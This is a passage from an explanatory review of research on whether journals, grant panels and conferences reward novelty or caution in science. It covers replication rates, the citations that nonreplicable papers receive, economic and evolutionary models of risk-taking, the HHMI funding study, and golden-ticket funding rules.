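Wang and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion from published papers. They compared journals' impact factors, roughly the average number of citations a journal's papers receive in their first two years. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of journals that published comparable papers. For moderately novel papers, the difference was about 10%. Before any adjustment, novel papers appeared in journals with higher impact factors than other papers did, so the result depends on which papers count as comparable.

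Wang and colleagues infer that novel papers face obstacles at the most prominent journals. Novel papers gain citations slowly, so an editor who wants a higher impact factor has a reason to reject them.

This is compatible with the findings from submitted manuscripts, because Wang and colleagues could see only where a paper was published, which depends on where its authors sent it as well as on the editors. Authors who expect a prominent journal to resist a novel paper may send it straight to a less prominent one that is likely to accept it.

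The two studies also define novelty differently. The top 1% that Wang and colleagues call highly novel is a far more extreme group than the most novel fifth in the other study, most of whose unusual pairs probably had precedents. In that study, the more novel papers also received more citations in the first year, so an editor who cared about the impact factor would want them. (Over five years, in a smaller sample, the relationship turned negative, but it changed with the adjustments.)

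Some of the 17% difference may be the penalty for breadth that Teplitskiy and colleagues found. A paper that cites more journals has more chances to contain a new pair, and the main analysis by Wang and colleagues adjusts for the number of references but not for the number of different journals.

Acceptance can also take longer for novel papers. Liang, Mao and Li (2022), in *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process?*, studied over 700,000 biomedical articles and measured novelty with a form of disruption score. As the score rose from −0.1 to 0.1, the predicted time from submission to acceptance rose from 100 to 137 days. Papers by prestigious authors were accepted faster, but this advantage shrank for more disruptive papers. Liang and colleagues think reviewers check claims that challenge accepted views more carefully, whoever makes them.

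The sample contains only accepted articles, so papers that wait a long time may still have a good chance of acceptance. The wait also includes the time authors spend on revisions. Disruption depends on citations that arrive after publication, so reviewers could not have been reacting to the score itself.

### How often do journals publish replications?

Scores based on references cannot distinguish replications from original studies, so researchers have had to count replications directly to study how editors treat them.

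In the best-known count, *Replications in Psychology Research*, Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012) searched everything published since 1900 in the 100 psychology journals with the highest five-year impact factors. About 1.6% of articles contained the term "replication". They examined 500 of those articles and judged 68% to be actual replications, which gives an overall rate of 1.07%. According to the review *Psychology, replication & beyond*, only 18% of the replications were direct, meaning they repeated the original method instead of adjusting it. On those figures, about one article in 500 was a direct replication.

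A later re-examination, *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging*, gave an estimate nearly twenty times higher. It sampled 1,224 psychology articles from before 2012 without first searching a database. Nearly 20% described some form of replication, such as duplicating a method or retesting an earlier finding. Databases hold few details of each article, so searching them for the word "replication" misses over 80% of the articles that contain one.

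These figures conflict less than they appear to, because the lower one mostly covers papers labeled as replications, while the higher one can include papers that repeat an earlier finding as part of a study of something else. For example, a psychologist might reproduce a known effect in one experiment and report a new variation on it in the next. If many of the articles counted in the higher figure are like this, journals publish a fair amount of replication, provided that it comes with a new finding.

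Surveys are more direct evidence of what journals prefer than the shortage of stand-alone replications, because researchers may seldom write them. *Psychology, replication & beyond* reports that almost three quarters of social science editors in an older survey preferred to publish novel findings rather than replications. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* reports that 54% of reviewers had the same preference.

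Some journals have become more welcoming to replications since then, at least in their instructions to authors. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* compared the websites of 51 social psychology journals over time. The share that welcomed replications rose from 12% in 2015 to 25% in 2022, but 71% still did not mention them. In economics, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer counted 56 comments on earlier papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2020, or about five a year.

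Even the most prominent journals can publish replications if there are enough of them to support a new claim. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which appeared in *Nature*, reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. By the usual test of statistical significance, 49.3% of the papers replicated. Few of those attempts would have been notable enough for *Nature* individually, but together they produced a new finding about the overall replication rate.

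### Do unreliable findings earn more citations?

Editors who want citations may have a reason to prefer a striking claim to a reliable one. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers whose findings three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers came from psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap remained after the replications were published, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

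Experts who bet on the replications beforehand predicted the results well. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore suggest that editors and reviewers could have spotted the doubtful findings, but applied lower standards because the findings were interesting. They say their data cannot establish this.

Papers that fail to replicate could collect more citations even if reviewers held every paper to the same standard, because surprising results attract more attention than expected ones and are more likely to be flukes. A reader made this point in a comment on a 2024 post on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. In the post, Gelman complained that a press release had misreported 153 extra citations as "153 times more", and agreed with his correspondent Carol Ting that one replication's p-value is a poor way to sort papers into replicable and nonreplicable.

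Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, disputed the result itself. Raff modelled citations per year, allowing for differences between fields, and found no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or the social sciences. In medicine and machine learning, papers that replicated received more citations.

One of Raff's objections is that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the citation counts equals their mean. In these data the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. The objection is weaker than it looks, because they used robust standard errors, which do not depend on that assumption.

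The choice of papers probably matters more. Raff found 139 papers in the data, not the 80 in the original sample, and could not determine why. Economics contributed 18 papers and *Nature* and *Science* 21, which leaves 100 psychology papers in Raff's sample but only 41 in the original, so Serra-Garcia and Gneezy seem to have kept only the psychology papers on which experts had placed bets. If so, the citation advantage of failed findings appears in a selected group of papers but not in the fuller sample, and should not be treated as a general rule.

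Papers do seem to be cited less after a failed replication. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared citations of 228 papers before and after they failed to replicate. They estimated that citations afterwards were 14% lower than they would otherwise have been, and that the decline grew over time. Other criticism of the same findings may have contributed to the decline.

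### "Lack of novelty" at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and one of the largest, ICLR, makes its reviews public even for rejected papers. *AppliedScientist* (2026) used an AI model to classify the criticisms of 500 rejected ICLR papers. Execution problems, such as missing comparisons or weak evidence, accounted for 48% of rejections, problems with the idea for 35%, and both for 17%. Problems with the idea therefore contributed to about half of the rejections, but they include lack of significance as well as lack of novelty, so the share due to lack of novelty alone must be smaller.

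Authors can do little about this objection once a reviewer has made it. In the same study, an AI system revised papers over several rounds in response to an AI reviewer. New experiments and clearer writing often resolved the reviewer's complaints about evidence, but rarely changed its judgement of novelty. Human reviewers might be easier to persuade.

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) offers similar evidence in its machine-generated rules for predicting ICLR decisions from the reviews. One rule lists "only a minor extension" and a lack of novelty among the signs of rejection, except when reviewers mainly want more experiments or clearer framing.

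Reviewers who ask for novelty may want a new idea rather than a new combination of existing ones. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) quotes an ICLR 2026 reviewer of a submission that joined four existing AI systems. This might well count as a new combination in Schumpeter's sense, but the reviewer described it as "primarily procedural integration of existing components", with no new formulation or insight.

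The official instructions are more favorable to extensions. NeurIPS, another leading conference, tells reviewers in its guidelines that originality does not require an entirely new method, and that new insights from evaluating existing methods are equally valuable. In 2026 the conference also let authors label a paper as a negative result, such as a finding that an established method fails, but *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026* warns that the bar for significance and originality is high for such papers.

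The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) comes closest to dropping the novelty requirement. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, a paper must support its claims with convincing evidence and be of interest to some readers, and neither criterion is about novelty. NeurIPS gave 64 TMLR papers a place at its 2026 conference, according to its announcement of a journal track.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which covers ICLR from 2017 to 2025, found that 71% of rejected papers disappear from the scholarly record and that review scores did not reflect how disruptive papers later proved to be. Reviewers may therefore be strict about novelty without being good at recognising the papers that will change the field.

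### A new claim on familiar ground

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, studied 15,328 *Nature Communications* papers and their reviews and found that reviewers and authors both emphasise new results. A new result does not require unusual references. A physicist who measures a well-studied material at an untried temperature can cite the same journals as a colleague who repeats an earlier measurement, so both papers can score high on conventionality even though only the first makes a new claim.

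Editors can therefore prefer conventional manuscripts by 19.9 points and still be reluctant to publish replications. At most journals, the manuscript most likely to be accepted is probably one that makes a new claim close to work the reviewers already know.

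## Why would one community reward both caution and novelty?

Grant panels tend to mark down the most novel proposals, while some journal editors prefer novel manuscripts and few want replications. Panel members and journal reviewers are often the same scientists, so a general attitude to novelty cannot explain the difference. Economists, biologists and philosophers have built mathematical models in which sensible people become cautious in one setting and adventurous in another. These models are very simple, and their results depend mostly on a few assumptions.

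### Hidden effort and safe projects

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, assume that hiring committees and prize juries can see a scientist's publications, but not how hard the scientist worked or how risky the projects were. Because a failed project could mean either bad luck with a bold idea or idleness, the community can reward only results. Scientists in the model don't mind scientific risk in itself, but they dislike uncertainty about their livelihoods.

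Suppose a safe project has a 0.9 probability of producing a result worth 1, a bold project has a 0.4 probability of producing a result worth 3, and failures are worth nothing. The bold project is worth more to science on average (0.4 × 3 = 1.2, compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9).

Now suppose that the reward for a result equals its value, and that a scientist's utility (how much the reward matters to them) is the square root of the reward. Each extra unit of reward then matters less than the one before, which is a common way to represent dislike of risk. The safe project has an expected utility of 0.9 × √1 = 0.9 and the bold one 0.4 × √3 ≈ 0.69, so the scientist chooses the safe one. The scientist would prefer the bold project only if the reward R for its success satisfied 0.4 × √R > 0.9, which means an R above about 5.1. The community would therefore have to reward the bold result about five times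 as much as the safe one, even though it is only three times as valuable.

If the community instead paid scientists in full for failed projects, it would remove their motive to work. If everyone worked on bold projects and received their average value of 1.2 whatever happened, each scientist's utility would be √1.2 ≈ 1.10. If effort lowers utility by 0.1, a scientist who works ends up with 1.00, while one who does nothing keeps 1.10.

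Scientists have a reason to avoid risk because the community can't see their effort. If effort were visible, the community could pay everyone the same and insist that they work. Gross and Bergstrom show that scientists would then have no reason to avoid risk, even if the riskiness of their projects stayed hidden.

A partial reward for failure is a compromise. If failures earned 0.3, and the reward for a bold success fell from 3 to 2.55 to offset this, the bold project would be worth 0.97 to a scientist and the safe one 0.95, before subtracting effort. Doing nothing would be worth 0.55. With only two projects to choose from, this small reward for failure is enough to get scientists to choose the bold one without leading them to do nothing.

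In the full model, however, scientists can choose any degree of risk, so rewarding a publication more than a failure pushes them at least somewhat towards safer projects. Gross and Bergstrom prove, under some technical conditions, that scientists take less risk than would be best for science when effort affects only the chance of a publishable result. For the case where effort also affects the result's value, Gross and Bergstrom give a numerical example with the same outcome but no general proof.

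In the model's main example, a scientist chooses a level of risk r and effort e, each between 0 and 1. The study produces a publishable result with probability e(1 − r), and publishable results have an average value of r. Average output is therefore er(1 − r), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at full effort and a risk of one half. Under the reward system that scientists like best, output is about 0.203, or 19% lower. A planner who cared mainly about output could reach 0.25 by rewarding major discoveries much more, but scientists would be worse off because more of them would end up with little.

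A community can reward both caution and ambition by rewarding scientists for publishing anything at all, which favours safe projects, and giving larger rewards for major results, which favours bold ones. Because scientists largely run their own reward system, they keep the rewards for major results too small to offset the incentive to choose safe projects.

The example depends heavily on how much scientists dislike risk. If utility were the reward to the power 0.8 instead of 0.5, the bold project would be worth 0.96 and the scientist would choose it. The example also depends on each scientist having only one project. Someone whose reward depended on the total value of three projects would slightly prefer three bold ones, with an expected utility of 1.65 against 1.63. Caution should therefore be strongest among people whose next job depends on one or two projects. Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge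 that real scientists can combine safe and risky projects, and can often publish something from a failed one.

Hidden effort probably does not fully explain caution, because drug developers also keep returning to familiar targets even though a drug company can watch its employees work. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025) instead emphasizes how visible failures are. In its model, concern for reputation does not generally make experts cautious if the safe option reveals nothing about their ability and outsiders see failures as readily as successes. Making failures more visible also makes highly reputed experts less cautious. The two explanations are compatible, since outsiders cannot tell a failed project they never hear about from idleness.

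### Judging a plan and judging a result

Hidden effort does not explain why grant panels and journals should differ. An earlier model of that difference, in Gross and Bergstrom's *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021), assumes that scientists value a study by how much its result changes beliefs.

Suppose the community gives a claim a 0.1 probability of being true, but one author gives it 0.6. A decisive test would move the community's belief up by 0.9 if the claim is true and down by 0.1 if it is false. A grant panel that shares the community's view expects a shift of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, while the author expects 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The alternative is to test a question whose two answers everyone considers equally likely. A decisive test of that question would move belief by 0.5 whatever the result, which is more than the panel expects from the first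 test but less than the author expects.

| Question | Shift if true | Shift if false | Panel expects | Author expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim the community doubts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Even question | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The panel prefers the even question. An author who needs no grant, and whom others will judge on the finished paper, prefers the doubted claim. The panel need not be prejudiced against bold ideas. It simply has to use its own beliefs to guess what the study will find, whereas a journal reviewer can look at the result. (Gross and Bergstrom's numerical examples use the square of the shift, which would give 0.09 for the panel, 0.49 for the author and 0.25 for the even question, so the order is the same.)

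The author's preference also requires that the result can persuade sceptics. Suppose the test is positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a positive result would raise the community's belief in the doubted claim only from 10% to about 31%, because a false alarm would be more likely than a true discovery. A negative result would lower it to about 3%. The author would now expect a shift of about 0.15 from the doubted claim and 0.30 from the even question, and would choose the even question too. Gross and Bergstrom point out that this may be why research stops once a community considers a question mostly settled, even if reasonable doubt remains.

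Real communities contain more than one dissenter, so Gross and Bergstrom also simulated a community with a majority camp and a minority camp. Each of 50 investigators looked at 15 questions and picked the most promising. Investigators who wanted to publish mostly chose claims that they believed and the community somewhat doubted. Those who wanted a grant chose questions on which the community as a whole was about evenly balanced.

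Reviewers may also disagree with each other, and the value they see in a study then depends on whose learning they consider. In one example, 70% of researchers are convinced that there is no life on Mars and 30% are equally convinced that there is. Anyone who changes their mind because of a result gains 1, and everyone else gains 0. Reviewers who consider only their own learning see no value in a decisive test, because they are already sure of the answer. Reviewers who consider what their colleagues would learn give it an average value of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A funder could therefore make panels more willing to settle controversies by asking reviewers how much the whole field would learn.

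The model fits the broad difference between panels and journals, but the studies of them do not test it directly. They mostly measured unusual combinations of topics or references, while the model concerns surprising claims. A better test would be to ask reviewers beforehand how likely each possible result is, and then compare their forecasts with their scores.

Authors may also be less bold than the model implies, because it ignores their dislike of risk. If an author's utility is the square root of the shift in belief, the doubted claim is worth about 0.70 and the even-odds question 0.71, so the author would narrowly choose the even-odds question even if the test were decisive.

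The author's choice is not necessarily good for science either. Gross and Bergstrom do not assume that the dissenting author is right. If 10% was the correct figure, nine in ten such tests will only confirm what everyone else thought. Review of finished work encourages overconfident people as much as people with real insight.

### Credit for being first

Journals' reluctance to publish replications must have some cause other than how much replications shift belief, because that shift should be large. About half of the social and behavioural science papers in the large replication project published in *Nature* failed to replicate. Without further information, then, a finding from those fields has about an even chance of holding up, and a decisive replication should shift belief in it by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

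One possible explanation is the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and little or none to later discoverers. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in 1957, using cases such as the dispute between Newton and Leibniz. Romero sets out the case for and against it in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017).

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that competition for credit helps a community spread its efforts across different approaches. Suppose one vaccine project has nine scientists and an 80% chance of success, while another has no scientists and a 20% chance. If team members share credit equally, and we ignore a newcomer's effect on the chances of success, a tenth scientist on the popular project can expect 0.8 / 10 = 0.08 of the credit, compared with 0.2 for working alone on the other. A scientist who cared only about backing the likeliest approach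 would join the popular project, but one who wants credit has a reason to try the neglected one. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued that giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first divides labour more efficiently, because a second discovery of the same thing adds nothing for society.

Romero replies that this holds only if the winner's finding is real. Journal reviewers check whether an experiment's methods look sound, but they don't repeat it, so the winner gets the credit before anyone has tested the result independently. Scientists at the drug company Amgen tried to replicate the findings of 53 landmark cancer papers. Only 11% held up, and the papers that failed had been cited about as often as those that succeeded. Raff's results fit Romero's argument in psychology, but not in medicine or machine learning.

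The rule also gives other scientists little reason to check results, because a successful replication comes second by definition. A failed replication could earn credit for being the first to show that the original was wrong. But a failure to find an effect is usually inconclusive by standard statistical methods, so the replicator has to make a further, disputed argument that the effect does not exist.

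Romero illustrates this with the psychologist Daryl Bem, who in 2011 reported nine experiments that seemed to show extrasensory perception. In one design, people were better at recalling words that they would practise only after the test. A leading psychology journal published the paper. When another team failed to replicate the effect in three laboratories, the journal rejected their report because it did not publish direct replications. It later accepted a different failed replication, which also analysed the combined results of earlier attempts. Romero suggests that this analysis helped the paper get accepted.

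In *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026), a survey of researchers in that field, more than half of the written responses mentioned the bias towards novelty. Some participants said that replications with extensions were also hard to publish. Their accounts support Romero's argument, though the people who wrote comments may be those with the strongest complaints.

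The priority rule is less strict in practice than in theory. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 1,611 races in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In each race, separate teams had deposited the same structure in a shared database before either could see the other's work. The losing team's papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning team's, but still had 44% of the pair's total. A strict priority rule would have given them nothing.

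But scientists thought the penalty was much larger. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, respondents expected to lose 59% of their citations if a competitor published first, and estimated a 27% chance of this happening between submission and publication. The actual chance was about 3%. An exaggerated fear of coming second could discourage replication even if the real penalty is moderate.

The losing teams also differ from replicators because they had finished their work before anyone published the answer. Hill and Stein found that top journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper that had not yet been submitted when a competitor published. A scientist who repeats a published study is always in that position. The 44% share is therefore evidence against a strict priority rule, but not against Romero's claim about replication.

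Romero limits his argument to fields that rely on experiments. In mathematics, a referee can often check the proof itself, so credit is less likely to go to an unverified result.

### Can students inherit boldness?

Caution could also spread without any scientist responding to incentives. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) modeled laboratories as a population under natural selection. Labs that publish more produce more students who found labs, and the students copy their teachers' habits. In one version of the model, a replication earned half as much credit as a new result but was certain to be published. The share of replications rose slowly, to only about 8%, because careless work on new hypotheses earned more credit. Even if half of all studies were replications, careless labs still came to dominate.

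O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, adapted this model to risk. Each simulation starts with 100 labs, roughly half of them cautious and half risky, and repeats these steps 1,000 times:

1. Each lab attempts a project. Cautious labs succeed 80% of the time and earn 1 credit for a success. Risky labs earn more for a success but succeed less often, and some never do.
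2. The oldest lab in a random sample closes.
3. The lab with the most accumulated credit in another random sample trains a student, who opens a new lab of the same type.

In one setting, a risky success earns 7 credits, and the labs' chances of success range from 0 to 18%. Cautious labs average 0.8 credits per project and risky labs only about 0.36, but the best risky labs average 1.26. These labs accumulate the most credit and train the most students, so risky science often takes over if students inherit their teacher's chance of success.

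Fiercer competition makes this more likely, because then only the very best labs train successors. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had suggested that competition for jobs makes science more conservative. O'Connor's result weakens that argument but does not refute it, because the model leaves out the pressure on young scientists to publish quickly.

The outcome changes if success at risky science is hard to pass on. A student of someone who documents salamander ecology can do the same, but a student of Einstein cannot be expected to repeat his success. When students of risky labs draw a new chance of success at random instead of inheriting their mentor's, they do no better on average than other risk-takers, and cautious labs usually take over. Larger rewards for bold discoveries then help less, because the labs that earn them cannot pass on their success.

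O'Connor presents this as a possible explanation, not a description of what happened. In the model, students cannot switch strategy, which is unrealistic in a way that could matter. Many students of a successful pioneer probably spend their careers extending the pioneer's discovery. If so, a bold success would produce a large group of cautious researchers. O'Connor did not model this effect, but it would fit a science in which researchers celebrate the founders while most work close to familiar topics.

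### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

These models mostly treat the rules of evaluation as fixed, but in practice authors and reviewers adapt to each other. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how both groups adapt. In the model, authors choose between work designed to pass review and exploratory work. Reviewers choose between checking a paper carefully and relying on signals that take little effort to assess, such as polished presentation or a familiar set of experiments. In each group, the more rewarding choice gradually becomes more common.

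The main example uses these invented figures:

| | Work designed to pass review | Exploratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate under careful review | 45% | 65% |
| Acceptance rate under cheap signals | 65% | 45% |
| Cost to the author | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Scientific value if accepted | 0.6 | 1 |

An accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. If y is the share of reviews that rely on signals that take little effort to check, work designed to pass review has an advantage of −0.1 + 0.4y over exploratory work, so it benefits the author more once y exceeds a quarter. Reviewers prefer these signals once more than half of authors write to pass review, because such work adds to their workload.

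The community ends up in one of two stable states. Either authors explore and reviewers check carefully, or authors write to pass review and reviewers rely on superficial signals. Both states have an acceptance rate of 65%, so counting a journal's papers would not reveal that accepted work contributes 0.65 per submission in the first state and only 0.39 in the second.

The model's main addition is that two communities with identical rules can settle in opposite states because they started with different habits. Neither authors nor reviewers can easily escape the worse state alone, since an exploratory author would face superficial reviewers and a careful reviewer would face a heavy workload. A temporary reward for careful reviewing can have a lasting effect, but only if it continues until enough authors have changed too. In Liu and colleagues' example, a permanent reward above 0.2 would be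 enough to move the community out of the worse state, as would independent careful review of more than 75% of submissions.

The good state requires careful reviewers to accept exploratory work at a rate more than 10 percentage points higher than other work, because exploratory work reduces an author's payoff by an extra 0.1. If they accepted both kinds equally often, authors would always do better by writing to pass review. The evidence does not clearly support the assumption that careful reviewers favour exploration. In the grant experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, experts working alone gave the most novel proposals low scores. But those experts were judging plans, and careful reviewers of finished work may behave differently.

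The link between workload and superficial reviewing is more plausible. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) describes a similar cycle, in which journals with too few reviewers ask less qualified people or overload the ones they have. Review becomes less accurate, so more authors submit to journals that would once have been likely to reject them, and the workload grows again. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers' average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025, in 73,089 reviews from 45 venues. This is consistent with an overloaded review system, but less confident reviewers are not necessarily less careful.

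Lu and colleagues also simulated reviewers who favour work like their own. When the people who submitted most papers also did more of the reviewing, accepted papers clustered around a few established tastes. The simulation has only 100 scientists and hand-picked settings, so it shows that this narrowing can happen but not how common it is.

Liu and colleagues worry mainly about defensive research, which answers familiar objections and avoids uncertain questions. But their equations don't specify what the low-effort signals are, so the result need not be defensive research. Authors gain by being cautious when reviewers look for standard methods and a full set of experiments. If reviewers are instead impressed by new terms and original-looking frameworks, the same feedback would reward papers that seem novel, whether or not they contain a new claim.

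## What happens when the incentives are changed?

Gross and Bergstrom's model predicts that scientists would take more risks if they were penalized less for failure. Most of the evidence on scientific rewards cannot test this, because it compares papers or proposals judged under the same rules. A better test would compare similar scientists under different rules, or use a rule change made for reasons unrelated to the research.

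### Long appointments and a lenient first review

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third anyway. By his own account, he would have lost his NIH funding if he had not produced strong data in time. The work won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize.

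*Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) describes a similar case, that of the biochemist Katalin Karikó, whose work later made mRNA vaccines possible. Funders repeatedly rejected her applications. Her collaborator Drew Weissman paid for some of their early work from an NIH grant that had no direct connection to mRNA. These cases suggest that scientists benefit from being free to redirect their money, but cases in which scientists ignored their reviewers and failed are rarely reported.

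*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; published in 2011) looked for more systematic evidence by comparing scientists on NIH grants with investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US nonprofit that funds biomedical research. At the time, an NIH grant often lasted only three years, paid for a specified project and stopped if the scientist failed to renew it. HHMI usually appointed investigators for five years, let them change projects freely, and gave those it dropped two more years of support.

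HHMI's first review was lenient. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at that review and 28.3% of the remaining ones at the second. Investigators who had published more were more likely to keep their appointments at the second review, but not at the first.

Azoulay and colleagues also use a small model to show why the freedom to change projects matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a conventional project has a 50% chance of success in each round. An unfamiliar project has a 40% chance in the first round, and a first success raises its chance in the second to 80%. Over two rounds, a scientist can expect one success from the conventional project, but only 0.8 from the unfamiliar one if they must stick with it. If they can return to the conventional project after a failure, they can expect 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02 successes, so the unfamiliar project becomes worth trying.

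### More hits, but how many more failures?

The study began with 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Azoulay and colleagues had no data on the runners-up, so they used 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes as a comparison group. These prizes were small, and the winners still needed other grants, especially from the NIH.

They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their highly cited papers, NIH funding, career age, gender, degree and type of laboratory. They then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI investigators. Four investigators had records too strong to match, and 45 prize winners had almost no chance of appointment, so the final comparison covered 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. The preferred estimates compare how much each group's output changed after the appointments:

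| Papers, by citations within their year | Gain for HHMI investigators |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% |
| Top 25% | 31% |
| Top 5% | 55% |
| Top 1% | 97% |

The last figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 215%. But highly cited papers increased more than papers overall, so HHMI investigators did not just publish faster. The two groups' output did not diverge until four or five years after appointment, so an evaluation after three years would have found no difference between them.

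If the investigators were also taking more risks, they should have had more failures. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a "flop" if it ranked lower by citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. They report 35% more flops among HHMI investigators, and consider this important evidence because picking the best scientists would not by itself have led to more flops.

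The rise in flops is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is a rise in their number and the investigators also published more papers. The two weighted estimates put flops 31% and 37% higher, and the corresponding estimates for all papers are 26% and 25% higher. Flops per paper therefore rose by only about 4% to 9%. By the same methods, papers in the top 1% rose by 94% and 126%, far more than total output. The investigators clearly had more successes, but the evidence that they also failed more often is thin. (Projects that never produced a paper are missing here too.)

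HHMI investigators changed topics more than the prize winners did. Azoulay and colleagues compared the subject keywords on each scientist's papers before and after the appointments. On average, 8.5% of an HHMI investigator's later keywords had also appeared on their earlier papers, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners, and the difference remained after weighting. HHMI investigators also used slightly newer keywords, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

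When HHMI investigators applied for NIH grants, reviewers scored their applications worse than those of the prize winners. This could be another case of the penalty for pivoting that Azoulay and Greenblatt found in NIH renewals. But the investigators may have put less effort into their applications because they already had generous funding.

### What selection could still explain

HHMI's judges looked closely at each nominee's plans, which the matching could not account for. Before weighting, the investigators averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Comparing each scientist's work before and after appointment removes fixed differences in talent. But the judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to do their best work or move in a new direction, and those people might have done so without HHMI. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge this possibility,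 but reply that the two groups had similar trends before the appointments and that similar judges had chosen the prize winners. However, those judges had chosen much earlier in the scientists' careers, when they had less evidence.

Even if selection explains none of the difference, the study measures the effect of the whole HHMI package. HHMI investigators had more money, prestige, expert feedback and security than scientists on NIH grants, and their laboratories may have attracted better students. They did not publish more papers per dollar of funding. The results are good evidence that the package helps outstanding scientists produce influential work, but they do not show how much of the gain came from tolerating failure.

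### Anonymous proposals and golden tickets

A funder can also change how it chooses proposals. Since 2017 the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has run the Villum Experiment, a programme for unorthodox ideas. Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* explains that reviewers assess proposals independently, without knowing who the applicants are. Each reviewer also has a "golden ticket" to choose one proposal for support, whatever scores the others give it. Villum Fonden says its board can still reject that proposal if there are strong arguments against it.

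The grants are fairly small. In the second round, researchers could receive up to 2 million kroner each, according to University Post's *"Bold" ideas granted millions in research funding*.

Most research on the programme has examined how recipients experienced it. Aarhus University describes interviews with 24 recipients, and a 2026 study by Bloch and colleagues used interviews and surveys to learn how recipients saw risk. Recipients can say whether they felt free to take risks, but their accounts can't show whether the programme chose better research than an ordinary panel would have. The programme also introduced anonymity, independent scoring and golden tickets together, so even if it succeeded, it would be unclear which of them had worked.

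The US National Science Foundation has proposed its own trials of golden tickets in its budget request for 2027. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) simulated the choice using old review scores for conference papers, not grant proposals. It applied different rules to 10,625 papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected between 2017 and 2024. Each rule could select a number of rejected papers equal to 10% of those accepted that year. Wang then compared the selected papers' citations over two years with those expected from a random draw of rejected papers.

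| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Gain over a lottery, in citation percentiles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement between reviewers | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The last rule, which represents the golden ticket, ranks papers by the gap between their two highest scores, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. Papers chosen this way did no better than papers chosen by lottery and 7.75 percentile points worse than the runners-up, the rejected papers with the best average scores. Wang also compared 698 pairs of rejected papers with the same average score. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who scored it above the approximate bar for acceptance. The difference in later citations was close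 to zero.

These results suggest that a lone high score adds little information to the average. They are weaker evidence about real golden tickets, because a reviewer with only one ticket would probably use it on a paper they had scored very highly. The rule based on the highest single score may be closer to that choice, and it did almost as well as the average. But its advantage disappeared after adjustment for the average, so it offers no reason to prefer tickets to funding the runners-up. A reviewer might also use knowledge that the scores don't capture.

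The outcome measure also suits the purpose of golden tickets poorly. Funders use them to find rare breakthroughs, but Wang compares average citations over two years, a period in which Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found highly novel papers at a disadvantage. Wang found citation records for only 70% of the rejected papers, and the reviewers judged finished papers rather than plans.

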